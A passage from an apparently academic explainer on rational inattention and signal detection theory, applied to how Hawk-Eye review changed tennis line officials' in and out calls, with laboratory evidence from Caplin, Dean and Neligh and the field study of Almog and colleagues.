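Accuracy can't fall in the basic advice model but can fall under review, because advice changes only the person's starting belief, whereas review changes only the stakes. When the stakes are equal, accuracy is 88% for a person who starts out unsure and higher for one who starts out nearly certain, so information that pushes beliefs towards either end can only raise average accuracy. Boyacı and colleagues prove that this remains true even if the person partly distrusts the machine. At c = 0, review gives an official less reason to look, with no change in starting belief to offset this.

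Other theories consider how paying attention makes people feel. In *Emotional Inattention* (2023), the economists Lukas Bolte and Collin Raymond let attention affect people's feelings as well as their choices, so someone may avoid thinking about an unpleasant matter. In Pagel's *A News-Utility Theory for Inattention and Delegation in Portfolio Choice*, investors dislike bad news more than they like good news, so they prefer not to look at their portfolios most of the time.

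A line judge can't put off bad news by not looking, as an investor can, because the screen shows the result to the whole stadium either way. Looking closely beforehand makes a bad result less likely, so in the tennis model the pain of being overruled, which comes after the call, gives the official a reason to pay attention. The prediction would change if the fear of being overruled made concentrating harder or more unpleasant. For the official at c = −2, the stake has risen from 1 to 1.4. If anxiety also raised κ from 0.5 to more than 0.7, initial accuracy would fall below the 88% that the same official managed without review, even though the penalty was equal for both mistakes.

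### Predictions for line calls

If the two mistakes carry equal penalties and review corrects them equally often, initial accuracy should move in the direction that c implies, and should move further where players catch more mistakes. Final accuracy should rise if the penalty is −1 or worse, but may rise or fall if it is milder.

The official's behaviour may also change a great deal while accuracy stays almost the same. At κ = 1 and even odds, an official with equal stakes of 1 gets 73% of calls right, with an error rate of 27% both for balls that are in and for balls that are out. If the stake rises to 1.5 for balls that are in, accuracy rises only to 74%, but the official now makes the wrong call on just 11% of the balls that are in and on 40% of those that are out.

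The mix of errors depends on correction rates as well as penalties. In the tennis data, Almog and colleagues found that review corrected 33.8% of mistaken in calls and 21.6% of mistaken out calls on balls within 100 mm of the line. Suppose officials minded both kinds of reversal equally, with κ = 0.5 and even odds that a ball was in or out. At c = 0, the higher correction rate would make officials more willing to risk mistaken in calls. They would get 25% of out balls and 15% of in balls wrong, compared with 12% of each without review. At c = −2, the higher correction rate would instead make them more wary of mistaken in calls, and they would get 6% of out balls and 8% of in balls wrong.

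In both of those cases, the two error rates move in the same direction. For mistaken out calls to become rarer while mistaken in calls become more common, the stakes of the two errors have to differ by more, which at these correction rates would require a distinctly heavier penalty for mistaken out calls. This shift is therefore better evidence of unequal penalties than a change in accuracy would be, although a change in officials' expectations before they look could also produce it.

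The comparison of responses on easy and hard calls assumes, as Almog and colleagues do, that κ measures difficulty. The table gives initial accuracy with equal penalties, a correction rate of 0.4 and even odds.

| Attention cost κ | c = 0 | No review, or c = −1 | c = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.9% | 88.1% | 94.3% |
| 1 | 64.6% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| 2 | 57.4% | 62.2% | 66.8% |
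| 5 | 53.0% | 55.0% | 57.0% |

Review has little effect on the easiest and hardest calls. Officials get the easiest ones right with almost no effort, and on the hardest ones extra effort improves accuracy so little that they make almost none under any of these penalties. Between these extremes, the safety-net effect peaks around κ = 0.5 in this table, and the gain from a heavy penalty peaks around κ = 1. Tennis errors before review imply rough attention costs of 0.4 for balls between 20 and 100 mm from the line and 1.4 for closer ones. At these values, slackening at c = 0 would lower accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the farther balls and 7 on the closer ones. Extra effort at c = −2 would raise it by about 5 points on the farther balls and 6 on the closer ones.

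Unequal penalties can raise accuracy on easy calls and lower it on hard ones. Raising the stake from 1 to 1.5 only when the ball is in improves accuracy from 88% to 91% on easy calls (κ = 0.5), where looking harder takes little enough effort to be worthwhile. On hard calls (κ = 2), the same change reduces accuracy from 62% to 58%.

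## Telling less attention from a changed threshold

Almog and colleagues acknowledge that they do not observe how much effort tennis officials put into watching the line, and that the accuracy of initial calls depends both on what officials noticed and on the rule they used to turn it into a call. Researchers have only the calls and where the balls landed, and must work out from these whether officials watched less closely, or watched as closely as before but became more reluctant to make one of the two calls, "in" or "out".

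### Reading the calls

The error rate is the simplest measure, but it does not separate the two explanations. The table gives invented counts for an official who judges 100 balls that are in and 100 that are out. The official sees equally well in every row, and only the threshold for calling a ball out changes.

| Threshold for an out call | Balls in, called in | Balls in, called out | Balls out, called in | Balls out, called out | Share called in | Accuracy |
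|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 69 | 31 | 7 | 93 | 38% | 81% |
| Middle | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 50% | 84% |
| High | 93 | 7 | 31 | 69 | 62% | 81% |
| Very high | 98 | 2 | 50 | 50 | 74% | 74% |

An official who moves from the middle threshold to the very high one gets ten more calls in every 100 wrong, and might seem to have stopped concentrating. One who moves from the low threshold to the middle one might seem to be trying harder. Moving from the low threshold to the high one doesn't change the official's accuracy, but most of the mistakes are now wrong "in" calls, whereas before most were wrong "out" calls.

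The share of balls called in reflects these changes. But it also rises if players hit more balls in, so it is useful only when the balls are comparable.

Psychologists separate eyesight from threshold with *signal detection theory*. They suppose that each ball leaves an impression that varies around the truth in a bell-shaped way, and that the person calls the ball in if the impression passes some cut-off. Let H be the share of in balls that the official calls in, and F the share of out balls that the official calls in. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

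sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how far apart an official's impressions of in and out balls are, relative to how much those impressions vary. The criterion is zero for an official who leans neither way and negative for one who leans towards calling balls in. In the table, sensitivity is about 2 in every row, while the criterion falls from 0.5 to 0, then −0.5, then −1.

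Hawk-Eye measures distances, so researchers can do better than sorting balls into two groups. They can plot the probability of an in call against the distance from the line, which gives a *psychometric curve*. It starts near zero for balls well outside, climbs steeply around the line and levels off near one for balls well inside. If x is how far inside the line the ball landed (negative for balls outside), the curve is

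probability of an in call = Φ((x − t) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, σ is the spread of the official's impressions and t is the point at which the official is equally likely to make either call. A smaller σ makes the curve steeper, and a change in t slides it sideways.

Suppose σ is 30 mm and t is exactly on the line. The official calls "in" 84% of the balls that land 30 mm inside and 16% of those that land 30 mm outside. If t moves 10 mm outwards, the figures become 91% and 25%, so mistaken "out" calls become rarer and mistaken "in" calls more common. If t stays on the line and σ falls to 20 mm, the figures become 93% and 7%, so both mistakes become rarer. Researchers can look for this pattern in real data, because a shift in the threshold pushes the two error rates in opposite directions, while better eyesight or more attention usually reduces both.

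The same approach works for baseball. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) estimate where umpires switch between calling a ball and a strike at each edge of the strike zone, and how sharply they switch. They take the location of the switch to indicate the criterion and its sharpness to indicate sensitivity, but note that this interpretation depends on their model of how umpires respond.

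A curve that pools several officials can make their eyesight look worse than it is, because they may switch between "out" and "in" at different points. Suppose two officials both have a σ of 20 mm, but one switches 20 mm outside the line and the other 20 mm inside it. Together they call "in" on 74% of the balls that land 20 mm inside, while an official with the same eyesight who switched at the line would do so on 84%. The pooled curve is flatter, as it would be if the officials had poorer eyesight. The tennis records do not identify individual officials, so researchers cannot rule out this effect.

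Error rates from before review suggest that one simple curve does not describe tennis officials' errors well. If balls landed evenly at all distances from the line and officials favored neither "in" nor "out", a σ of about 22 mm would produce the observed 33% error rate within 20 mm of the line, but only about 3% between 20 and 100 mm, where the observed rate was 9%. Pooling, errors in reconstructing the calls, and fast serves, which are harder to judge than other shots, may each account for part of the difference.

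### When one stake moves both

In its basic form, signal detection theory treats sensitivity as fixed and lets the person choose only the criterion. Under rational inattention, the official chooses both. In an earlier example with even odds and κ = 0.5, doubling the stake for balls that were in led the official to miscall about 1% of them and 15% of the balls that were out. In signal-detection terms, sensitivity rose from 2.4 to 3.2 and the criterion moved from 0 to −0.6. A curve that both steepens and shifts is therefore not evidence of two separate causes.

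The criterion can move even when the official weighs the two mistakes as before. Suppose an official with κ = 0.5 is 70% sure beforehand that the ball is in, and review cuts the stakes of both mistakes from 1 to 0.6.

| Both stakes | Balls in, called in | Balls out, called in | Share called in | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 30% | 76% | 2.3 | −0.6 |
| 0.6 | 96% | 67% | 87% | 1.3 | −1.1 |

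This official still makes whichever call they think is more likely to be right, but they look less and so rely more on their initial expectation that the ball is in. From the error rates alone, they would seem to have become reluctant to call balls out. The safety-net effect shows up here as a fall in sensitivity, and a reader who looked only at the share of balls called in would have mistaken it for a change of threshold.

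Average accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. When the stake rose from 1 to 1.5 only for balls that are in, accuracy went up by about three points on easy balls (κ = 0.5) and down by about four on hard ones (κ = 2). If half the balls are of each kind, overall accuracy is 75% both before and after. A researcher who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that officials had not responded, although they had become more attentive to easy balls and less attentive to hard ones.

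### Would another call have paid?

Curves describe how officials call, but they do not show whether the calls make sense as choices by someone for whom attention takes effort. Economists test this with *state-dependent choice data*, a record of how often a person takes each action in each state of the world. For a line official, the data are four counts, as in the rows of the first table. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) combines two tests of such data, one of which Caplin had developed with Daniel Martin.

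The test from the work with Martin is called *No Improving Action Switches*. A researcher takes all the calls of one kind and checks whether the official would have done better, on the whole, by making the opposite call every time. Suppose an official makes these 100 calls:

| | Ball was in | Ball was out |
|---|---|---|
| Called in | 52 | 18 |
| Called out | 18 | 12 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the official fails the test. Only 12 of the 30 out calls were right, so calling all 30 balls in would have been right 18 times. The official did not make good use of whatever they noticed. But neither failing nor passing shows how much effort an official made. For example, someone who never looks at the ball can pass by always making the call that is more likely to be right.

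Whether the official passes depends on the stakes. If a mistaken in call is twice as bad as a mistaken out call, the 12 correct out calls are worth 24, which is more than the 18 the official would have gained by calling those balls in. The in calls also pass, by 52 to 36. In this example, the official passes as long as a mistaken in call is between 1.5 and about 2.9 times as bad as a mistaken out call. A researcher willing to assume that officials use their information sensibly can therefore use the test to infer their stakes, which is one way to bound the overruling penalty c.

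The other test, *No Improving Attention Cycles*, compares situations with different stakes. Caplin and Dean illustrate it with a person who faces two equally likely states. In one situation, a right answer pays 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, and the person is right two-thirds of the time. In the other, a right answer pays 10 in either state, and the person is right three-quarters of the time.

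| Situation | Payoff with the attention actually used | Payoff after exchanging attention |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers pay 10 and 20 | 10 | 11.25 |
| Right answers pay 10 and 10 | 7.5 | 6.67 |
| Total | 17.5 | 17.92 |

This person was more careful where less was at stake. Swapping how they paid attention in the two situations would raise the total payoff without changing the total cost of attention, because they would still look carefully once and carelessly once. This behaviour is therefore not optimal under any attention cost function.

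The argument works only if each way of looking takes the same effort in both situations. Researchers who compare officials before and after review began therefore need the balls in the two periods to be about equally hard to judge.

With two calls and even odds, the test comes down to a short formula. Let R be the share of right calls in a given state, and let Δ stand for the change from one situation to the other. The official passes if

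Δstake(in) × ΔR(in) + Δstake(out) × ΔR(out) ≥ 0

Under rational inattention, overall accuracy must not fall if both stakes rise by the same amount. If only the stake for balls that are in rises, the official must get at least as many of those balls right but may do worse on the others, so overall accuracy can fall. The official at κ = 2 is consistent with this, because accuracy fell from 62% to 58% overall but rose from 62% to 91% on balls that were in.

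Caplin and Dean prove that if someone passes both tests, some attention cost would make their choices optimal. The two tests are therefore complete, but they are also lenient because the cost can take almost any form.

Caplin and colleagues derived a stricter test for people whose capacity for attention is fixed. Such a person could have used the same pattern of attention in any situation, so replacing the pattern they used in one situation with the pattern from another should never increase their expected reward. If the reward for a right answer rises and the states stay the same, accuracy must not change.

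### Do people look harder when it pays?

These tests are most convincing in the laboratory, where the experimenter sets the rewards. Caplin and Dean showed 46 students at New York University a screen with 100 red and blue balls. Either 49 or 51 were red, with equal probability, and the students had to decide which. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be certain. A right answer was worth $2, $10, $20 or $30, and each student answered 50 questions at each level. They knew that one of the 200 questions would be drawn at random for payment. Students were right 62% of the time at the lowest reward and 77% at the highest. Only one student clearly failed the test on switching actions, and 83% showed no significant failure of the test on exchanging attention.

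People can also direct their attention to the distinctions that earn them more. In another of Caplin and Dean's experiments, 24 students saw a screen with 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls. When the reward for telling 29 from 31 rose from $1 to $10, accuracy rose from 67% to 77%. With the same increase for telling 69 from 71, accuracy went from 63% to 68%, a difference that could easily be chance. An official who dreads one particular mistake would need to direct attention in a similar way, though these students could see roughly which pair they faced before counting.

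Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, repeated the basic experiment but paid participants in chances to win a fixed $40 prize, because a $30 prize may not be worth 15 times as much to someone as a $2 prize. A right answer raised the chance of winning by 5, 40, 70 or 95 percentage points. Accuracy among the 52 participants rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest, and 81% of participants showed no significant failure of either test.

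This response is in the direction rational inattention predicts, but it is much smaller than the mutual information model implies. People got 67% of answers right when a right answer was worth 5 points, which implies a κ of about 7. With that κ, they should get more than 99% right at 40 points, but they got about 71%. To account for the 75% they got right at 95 points, κ would have to be about 86, although the task had not changed.

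Averaging over people with different attention costs could produce some of this discrepancy, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy across pairs of rewards. Accuracy rose significantly less than mutual information implies in 66 of the 221 comparisons, and significantly more in only eight. If officials are like these participants, the examples that use mutual information overstate how much accuracy changes with the stakes, including how much officials would slacken when review catches their mistakes.

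Models that measure attention by mutual information also make wrong predictions near the boundary between the two answers, as they do with line calls. Dean and Neligh showed 23 people screens on which the number of red balls varied around 50, and offered them $10 for saying which side of 50 the number was on. The chance of a right answer rose by about three percentage points with each ball further from 50.

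The theory also predicts that the starting odds affect whether people look, but not the posteriors they reach if they do, and this prediction held up somewhat better. Dean and Neligh offered 54 people $10 for a right answer and raised the probability of one state from 50% to 60%, 75% and 85%. Only about 30% of those who should have stopped looking gave the likelier answer every time, as the theory predicts they all would, but this was more than the 0% to 13% among the others. People who should have kept looking reached similar posteriors in most comparisons.

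Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments bears on signal detection theory. In each question, participants could take a safe option worth 50 points or a gamble that paid slightly more than 50 in one state and less in the other. Most did not find it worthwhile to work out the state. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points in the state where the gamble was poor and nothing where it was good. This made working out the state worthwhile, and people who found that the third option would pay nothing took the gamble instead. In the state where the gamble was good, people chose it 56% of the time, up from 28%. That can't happen if people receive a fixed signal and only adjust their cut-offs, because an added option can then only take choices away from the existing ones. Sensitivity and criterion still usefully describe what people did, but sensitivity depends partly on how much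 attention people choose to give.

In the 2023 published version, Dean and Neligh conclude that a more general attention cost fits their data best. Under this cost, people can respond more flexibly to rewards, and some states are harder to tell apart than others.

### Tasks where rewards make no difference

Caplin and colleagues found in their reanalysis that judging angles was the exception. The experiment's 81 participants counted between 38 and 42 dots on a screen and, in a separate task, judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. In the quarter of the counting questions with the lowest rewards, their expected earnings were 6.18 points. They would have earned 9.25 with the attention they gave to the quarter with the highest rewards. For angles, the same change in attention would have lowered their expected earnings from 5.84 points to 5.74.

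Caplin and colleagues point out that people can count dots again but can't check an angle by putting in more effort. In the 2026 version of their paper, they call it an open question which kinds of judgement respond to rewards.

Other tasks fall in between. When people had to say whether a display of 24 shapes contained more heptagons or nonagons, accuracy rose from 63% at a reward of one point to 69% at 16 points, and was 68% at 32. When they had to say whether three or four of seven equations were correct, accuracy was about 83% at the lowest reward and 84% at the highest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

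As in the angle task, an official making a line call cannot look at the bounce again. Unlike in that task, the official's concentration can lapse over several hours of play, so they can pay less attention even if extra effort would improve their calls little. Rewards might then matter mostly by preventing lapses. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

### When other people affect the odds

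The participants in these experiments faced fixed odds, whereas officials deal with players, who choose where to aim and which calls to contest. An experiment at Hamburg University with 238 participants came closer to the officials' situation by having people trade with one another. A product was worth either 100 or 50 points to the buyer, who saw the price at once but could learn the value only by adding up 20 numbers within two minutes. If the buyer refused, some sellers received nothing and others received 20 points. The 20 points encouraged those sellers to risk asking the high price for a product of low value.

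Buyers' own payoffs were identical in both versions, but when sellers had the fallback, buyers who faced a high price accepted fewer poor products and refused fewer good ones. The mutual-information model predicts that they would refuse more good ones. If buyers refuse at the same posterior as before, and more of the high-priced products are poor, they should refuse more often, and some of those extra refusals should be of good products. In Dean and Neligh's experiment, posteriors stayed fairly stable when the odds changed, so the model's weak points seem to vary with the setting.

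The Hamburg buyers failed the test on switching actions because they refused so many offers that accepting them all would have earned more points. They passed once the model included a dislike of accepting an unfair offer. Adding an overruling penalty to an official's payoff is a similar change. Both changes need separate evidence that people have the feeling being added, because a researcher who adds a feeling whenever choices look mistaken can make almost any behaviour pass the test.

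Vivek Bhattacharya and Greg Howard's *Rational Inattention in the Infield* (2022) studies experienced professionals, in this case baseball pitchers and batters. It treats their contest as a guessing game in which each side tries to outwit the other and the value of guessing right depends on the situation. The paper finds evidence of rational inattention among the players, which makes it harder to dismiss the laboratory results as the behaviour of students with little at stake. But a batter's choices depend on what he expects the pitcher to do, so inferring the players' attention requires a model of both sides, whereas an umpire's call can be compared directly with where the ball went.

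## What happened to tennis calls after Hawk-Eye review

Once players could challenge calls, tennis officials began calling more of the closest balls in. They made more mistakes on balls just outside the line and fewer on balls just inside it, and their overall accuracy changed little. Almog and colleagues report these findings in the current version of their study, dated November 2026.

### Recovering the calls

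To reconstruct the officials' calls, Almog and colleagues started with the Hawk-Eye files for men's singles from March 2005 to March 2009. These files give the position of each bounce, the score and the winner of each point. To find the calls that review had reversed, the researchers used a list of 2,784 challenges from 2006 to 2008 that Ran Abramitzky and other economists had compiled from umpires' match sheets.

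The two sets of records overlap for 589 matches in 28 tournament editions (an edition is one year's running of a tournament). Another 109 matches, in seven editions, took place while Hawk-Eye was recording but players could not yet challenge calls. Six of these editions were in 2005, at Indian Wells, Miami, Queen's Club, Montreal, Cincinnati and Shanghai, and the seventh appears to be Queen's Club in 2006. The 698 matches contain about 474,000 bounces, 16,812 of them within 100 mm of a line.

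Clay-court tournaments never adopted review, but the study leaves them out as a comparison group because officials on clay could already call a doubtful ball in and let the receiving player ask for an inspection of the mark. The records also don't show which calls changed after an inspection.

Many entries in the challenge list lack the set or the game. The researchers matched challenges to bounces using the available details, including the score, the player and the distance from the line, and loosened the criteria over eight rounds. They then checked the results against video of 43 matches containing 144 challenges. The method placed 136 challenges at the right point and seven at the wrong one, and failed to place one.

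The researchers restored the calls that review had reversed, then looked for four signs of a mistaken call and checked them on the same videos.

| Sign in the records | Mistake it indicates | Confirmed on video |
|---|---|---|
| A player hits a ball out but wins the point | Mistaken in call | 54 of 55 |
| A ball lands out and at least three more strokes follow | Mistaken in call | 24 of 25 |
| Every stroke lands in, but the player who hit last loses | Mistaken out call | 23 of 25 |
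| A first serve lands in, but another serve follows | Mistaken out call | 36 of 43 |

The last sign also picks up lets, where the serve clips the net and the server hits again. It is unreliable for balls further from the line, where only 7 of 23 suspected mistakes were real, so the study uses it only within 40 mm. The study must therefore miss some mistaken out calls on serves that landed deeper in the box, but that should be equally true with and without review.

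Mistaken "in" calls may be slightly easier to detect once players can challenge. If a ball lands out, the officials let play continue, and the receiver hits an immediate winner, the records look the same as if an official had called the ball out. A receiver who stops and challenges instead puts the mistake on record. This could explain some of the rise in mistaken "in" calls, but probably not much. When the researchers relaxed the second sign to allow two further strokes, they found only one more real mistake in the 43 matches, and wrongly flagged 24 other points as mistakes.

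### More in calls near the line

To compare editions with and without review, Almog and colleagues sort the balls into ten bands, each 20 mm wide, from 100 mm outside the line to 100 mm inside it. Their regression has the form

chance of a mistake = α_b × review + effect of the distance band + controls

Here review is 1 in editions that had Hawk-Eye review and 0 in the others, and α_b is the change in mistakes in band b. The controls are ball speed, the score, the game and set, whether the point was in a tie-break, and the round and tier of the tournament.

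Without review, officials mistakenly called "in" on about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. Just inside the line, mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points in the band closest to the line and by an average of 5.9 points across the two closest bands. Among all balls within 20 mm of the line, the share called "in" rose from 42.8% to 49.0%.

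Before review, officials leaned towards calling balls out when they landed within 20 mm of the line. They got about a third of these calls wrong overall, but only a quarter when the ball was out. If similar numbers landed on each side of the line, they must have got about 41% wrong when the ball was in. Under review, the error rates were about 34% for balls that were out and 37% for balls that were in, so officials had largely stopped favouring "out" but had not begun to favour "in".

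These rates imply that the point at which officials were equally likely to call a ball in or out moved only a few millimetres, from 4 or 5 mm inside the line without review to within about 1 mm of the line under review. Hawk-Eye's average error is 3.6 mm. Random errors of that size would affect both periods alike, but a change in the system that moved its readings outwards by about 4 mm on every line would have produced the same pattern without any change in the calls.

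In the 2025 version, Almog and colleagues reported that the curves relating "in" calls to the ball's distance from the line have similar slopes with and without review. They interpreted this as a sign that officials had changed their calls but not the information they took in. The counts in the current version allow a rough check of this interpretation using sensitivity and criterion, two measures from signal detection theory.

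| Balls within 100 mm of the line | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Balls in that officials called out | 15.1% | 11.8% |
| Balls out that officials called in | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| Sensitivity | 2.19 | 2.30 |
| Criterion | 0.06 | −0.04 |

If calls were independent of one another, the change in the criterion would be about three times its standard error, and the change in sensitivity less than twice its standard error. The evidence that officials changed their threshold is therefore stronger than the evidence that they paid closer attention, although they may have done both. Similar slopes are also consistent with rational inattention, because in that model a heavier penalty for one kind of mistake can move the threshold on hard calls while barely changing what the official learns.

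### Accuracy on serves and in rallies

For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, officials' error rate was 13.9% without Hawk-Eye review and 1.1 percentage points lower with it. The standard error is 0.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 2.7 points to an increase of about half a point. In 2024, Almog and colleagues presented this decrease as a main finding. They now treat it as a secondary result and note that it is not statistically significant at conventional levels.

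The estimate makes a large safety-net effect unlikely. Review corrected about 28% of the mistakes in this sample. If officials had not minded being corrected at all, the mutual-information model would predict about six more mistakes per 100 of these calls, using the rough attention costs of 0.4 and 1.4 that fit tennis. People in experiments respond less to stakes than that model implies, so officials could still have slackened slightly, especially if something else was improving their calls at the same time.

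The average also combines two rather different tasks. The table separates serves from all other shots, with changes and standard errors in percentage points.

| Shots | Distance from the line | Mistakes without review | Change under review | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serves | Within 100 mm | 13.7% | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Serves | 20–100 mm | 9.1% | −1.7 | 0.9 |
| Serves | Within 20 mm | 31.9% | +7.3 | 2.1 |
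| Other shots | Within 100 mm | 13.6% | −2.3 | 1.2 |
| Other shots | 20–100 mm | 8.0% | −2.0 | 0.9 |
| Other shots | Within 20 mm | 32.5% | −3.1 | 3.2 |

Officials became clearly worse at calling the closest serves, while their mistakes on other shots fell more generally. Serves average 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h, but officials know when a serve is coming and roughly where it will land, which seems to help. Without review, they miscalled 25.7% of the closest balls among the slowest quarter of serves and 40% among the fastest quarter of other shots, even though those serves were still faster.

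Daniel Martin told Kellogg Insight that serves and other shots pose very different attention problems, and that review had changed officials' decisions on serves and their attention on other shots. Officials may already have been watching serves as closely as they could, so they could change only their threshold for calling a ball in or out. During rallies, they may have been able to concentrate harder.

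This explanation is plausible, but it needs more than a difference in κ. Serves and other shots within 20 mm had almost the same error rate before review, so the simple model would give them almost the same κ, and the same change in stakes should have affected both similarly. There must have been a difference either in how much extra effort could improve calls, as there would be if officials' capacity for attention was nearly fixed on serves, or in how the stakes changed. The stakes may well have changed differently, because the remedy for a mistaken "in" call is milder on a first serve than in a rally.

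The two estimates for the closest balls differ by 10.4 points, more than twice the standard error of the difference if the estimates are independent. But the standard error of 2.1 for serves is suspiciously low. It is 3.2 without an allowance for similarities between calls in the same tournament, and such an allowance normally makes a standard error larger. The rise of 7.3 points is still more than twice 3.2, but it is also the most striking of several subgroup results, and the most striking result in a set is often partly luck.

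### How firm is the shift?

Tournaments did not adopt review at random. Nearly all of the seven editions without it came before the 28 with it. Five of the seven were Masters 1000 events, the tier just below the Grand Slams, compared with 13 of the 28. If officials became more willing between 2005 and 2008 to call close balls in for some other reason, that change would look like an effect of Hawk-Eye in this comparison.

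Almog and colleagues check for other explanations where their data allow. Shots were about as fast and as close to the lines in both groups of editions, and adding the controls changes the estimate just outside the line only from 8.5 to 8.6 points. The pattern appears in both the earlier and the later tournaments with review, and it remains after finer controls for speed and an allowance for differences between players. But most of these checks concern the balls and the players. The records don't identify the officials, so the study could not detect whether tournaments were hiring different people by 2007.

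The study also has less evidence than its large number of calls suggests. Matches in one edition share courts, cameras and many officials, and either all of them had review or none did, so the study groups its standard errors by edition. That gives 35 groups, only seven of which had no review. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for applied economists, warns that ordinary standard errors can be unreliable when a few groups provide most of the information on one side of a comparison. It recommends routinely using the wild cluster bootstrap.

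The method first fits the regression under the assumption that review had no effect. This leaves a residual for each call, the part the regression doesn't explain. For each edition, the method randomly either keeps all the residuals as they are or reverses all their signs. Adding them back to the fitted values gives an artificial data set in which review has no effect. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone would produce an estimate as large as the real one.

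This gives a p-value of 0.052 for the rise in mistaken "in" calls just outside the line and 0.256 for the fall in mistaken "out" calls just inside it. The second result is weak evidence on its own, so the study relies mainly on the contrast across the line, which is the change in the closest outside band minus the average change in the closest two inside bands. This contrast is 14.5 points, with a p-value of 0.034. It is a sensible measure because anything that made close balls harder to judge on both sides would largely cancel out. Its size depends somewhat on the choice of bands, since comparing only the closest band on each side would give 12.7 points.

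When the comparison is limited to tournaments that the data cover both with and without review, the contrast is 10.2 points, with a p-value of 0.152. Leaving out each tournament in turn gives estimates between 7.7 and 12.5 points, so no single event produces the result. The comparison is still imperfect because Shanghai used a carpet court in 2005 and hard courts afterwards.

The timing also gives some evidence that review changed officials' calls. The share of the closest balls that officials called in was falling by 0.62 percentage points a month before review and rising by 0.61 points a month afterwards. The p-value for the difference between these trends is 0.002, but the earlier trend is based on seven editions over about 15 months. Officials probably did start calling more close balls in, but the size of the shift is quite uncertain, and attributing it to review assumes that nothing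 else changed officials' habits at around the same time.

### Calls later in the same match

Comparing calls within one match avoids some of these problems because the officials and the court stay the same. Almog and colleagues tested whether officials called balls within 20 mm of the line differently after review had reversed an earlier call. Officials were less likely to call later close balls in after review reversed an in call, and more likely to after it reversed an out call. The response to reversed out calls was larger by 10.3 percentage points per reversal (p = 0.011), although in a more flexible version of the analysis the estimate is too imprecise to confirm this difference (p = 0.151).

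Part of this pattern would appear even if officials ignored the screen. An average match has only about five balls within 20 mm of a line. Suppose officials called three of the five in, including the first, which review reversed. Two of the other four were called in, so the rate of in calls falls from 60% to 50% simply because the reversed call is left out, even though officials seem to have become warier of calling balls in.

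Failed challenges provide a better comparison because they create the same arithmetic without correcting the official. A reversed "in" call moved later calls 6.7 points towards "out" compared with an upheld "in" call (p = 0.078). A reversed "out" call moved them 11.5 points towards "in" compared with an upheld "out" call (p = 0.004). Officials therefore seem to have reacted to being corrected. The asymmetry in this comparison is 4.8 points, less than half the earlier figure.

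It is less clear which officials reacted. A match usually has nine line judges and a chair umpire, and the next close ball after a reversal often lands on a different line. Either line judges learned from watching a colleague's call get reversed, or the chair umpire changed how readily they overruled line judges. The reversals were also not random, because players chose which calls to challenge and a crew having a bad day would have had more calls reversed.

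### Why call more balls in?

Almog and colleagues say their design cannot separate the possible reasons, because review changed how quickly and how publicly officials learned of their mistakes, as well as the consequences. Still, some explanations fit the evidence better than others.

The simplest explanation for officials calling more balls in would be that tennis authorities told them to. A leading official told the researchers that the authorities had not. This is one person's account of events many years earlier, but an official in that position would probably have known.

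Officials may also have been trying to have as few calls reversed as possible, but this would have given them little reason to prefer either call, because players challenged the two kinds of mistake on close balls at similar rates. Within 100 mm of the line, it would even have been a reason to call more balls "out", because mistaken "in" calls were corrected at a higher rate.

Officials might also have been thinking of their careers, since good performance earns them matches in the later rounds. But Hawk-Eye's readings did not count towards their grades in the first years, and Almog and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had no evidence, even anecdotal, of organisers punishing officials for calls that led to replays. The shift in errors looks larger in the early rounds than from the quarter-finals on. Less skilled officials might have reacted more, or those with more to gain might have, but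 the difference may also be chance.

Learning is a more serious alternative explanation. Officials without review had called too many close balls out, and Hawk-Eye could have shown them this. They may have made these errors because people tend to see a moving ball as further along its path than it is. UC Davis reports that the vision scientist David Whitney's team found 83 wrong calls in tennis matches, 84% of which were mistaken out calls. That figure probably exaggerates the habit, because a mistaken out call stops play and is easier to notice on a recording. *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis*, an analysis of two years of challenges, found no significant errors due to the ball's motion, but it covered only calls that players chose to challenge. Whatever the cause, officials showed this habit in the 2005 and 2006 tournaments.

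Officials seem to have changed their calls gradually and stopped near the point where wrong "in" calls and wrong "out" calls were equally common, as they would if they were learning to correct a bias. But correcting a bias should not have made them less accurate on the closest balls, and their error rate on the closest serves rose by 7.3 percentage points. Something seems to have made them willing to accept more wrong "in" calls on serves than good judgement alone would justify.

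Officials may have wanted to avoid disputes over whether to replay the point after a mistaken out call. That would explain why they called more balls in, and perhaps why a reversed out call affected them more than a reversed in call. It also explains the calls on the closest serves better than learning does. For other shots, learning would be at least as good an explanation, since officials became more accurate on them overall. Both probably played a part. Researchers could find out more by comparing how officials reacted when a reversal led to a clear award of the point and when it led to an argument over a replay.

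### What the changed calls are worth

Whatever its cause, the shift affects how much a tournament gains from review. Almog and colleagues count the mistakes at each stage for balls that landed within 100 mm of the line.

| Mistakes per 100 calls | Mistaken in calls | Mistaken out calls |
|---|---|---|
| Without review | 5.61 | 8.28 |
| With review, initially | 6.19 | 6.27 |
| Corrected by review | 2.09 | 1.35 |
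| Left standing under review | 4.10 | 4.92 |

For each kind of mistake, let w be the tournament's loss when the mistake stands and k the cost of putting it right, including any delay or dispute. Let E⁰ be the initial mistakes without review, E¹ the initial mistakes with it, and C the number that review corrects, all per call. Review is worth having if

the sum over both kinds of [w × (E⁰ − E¹) + C × (w − k)] is greater than H

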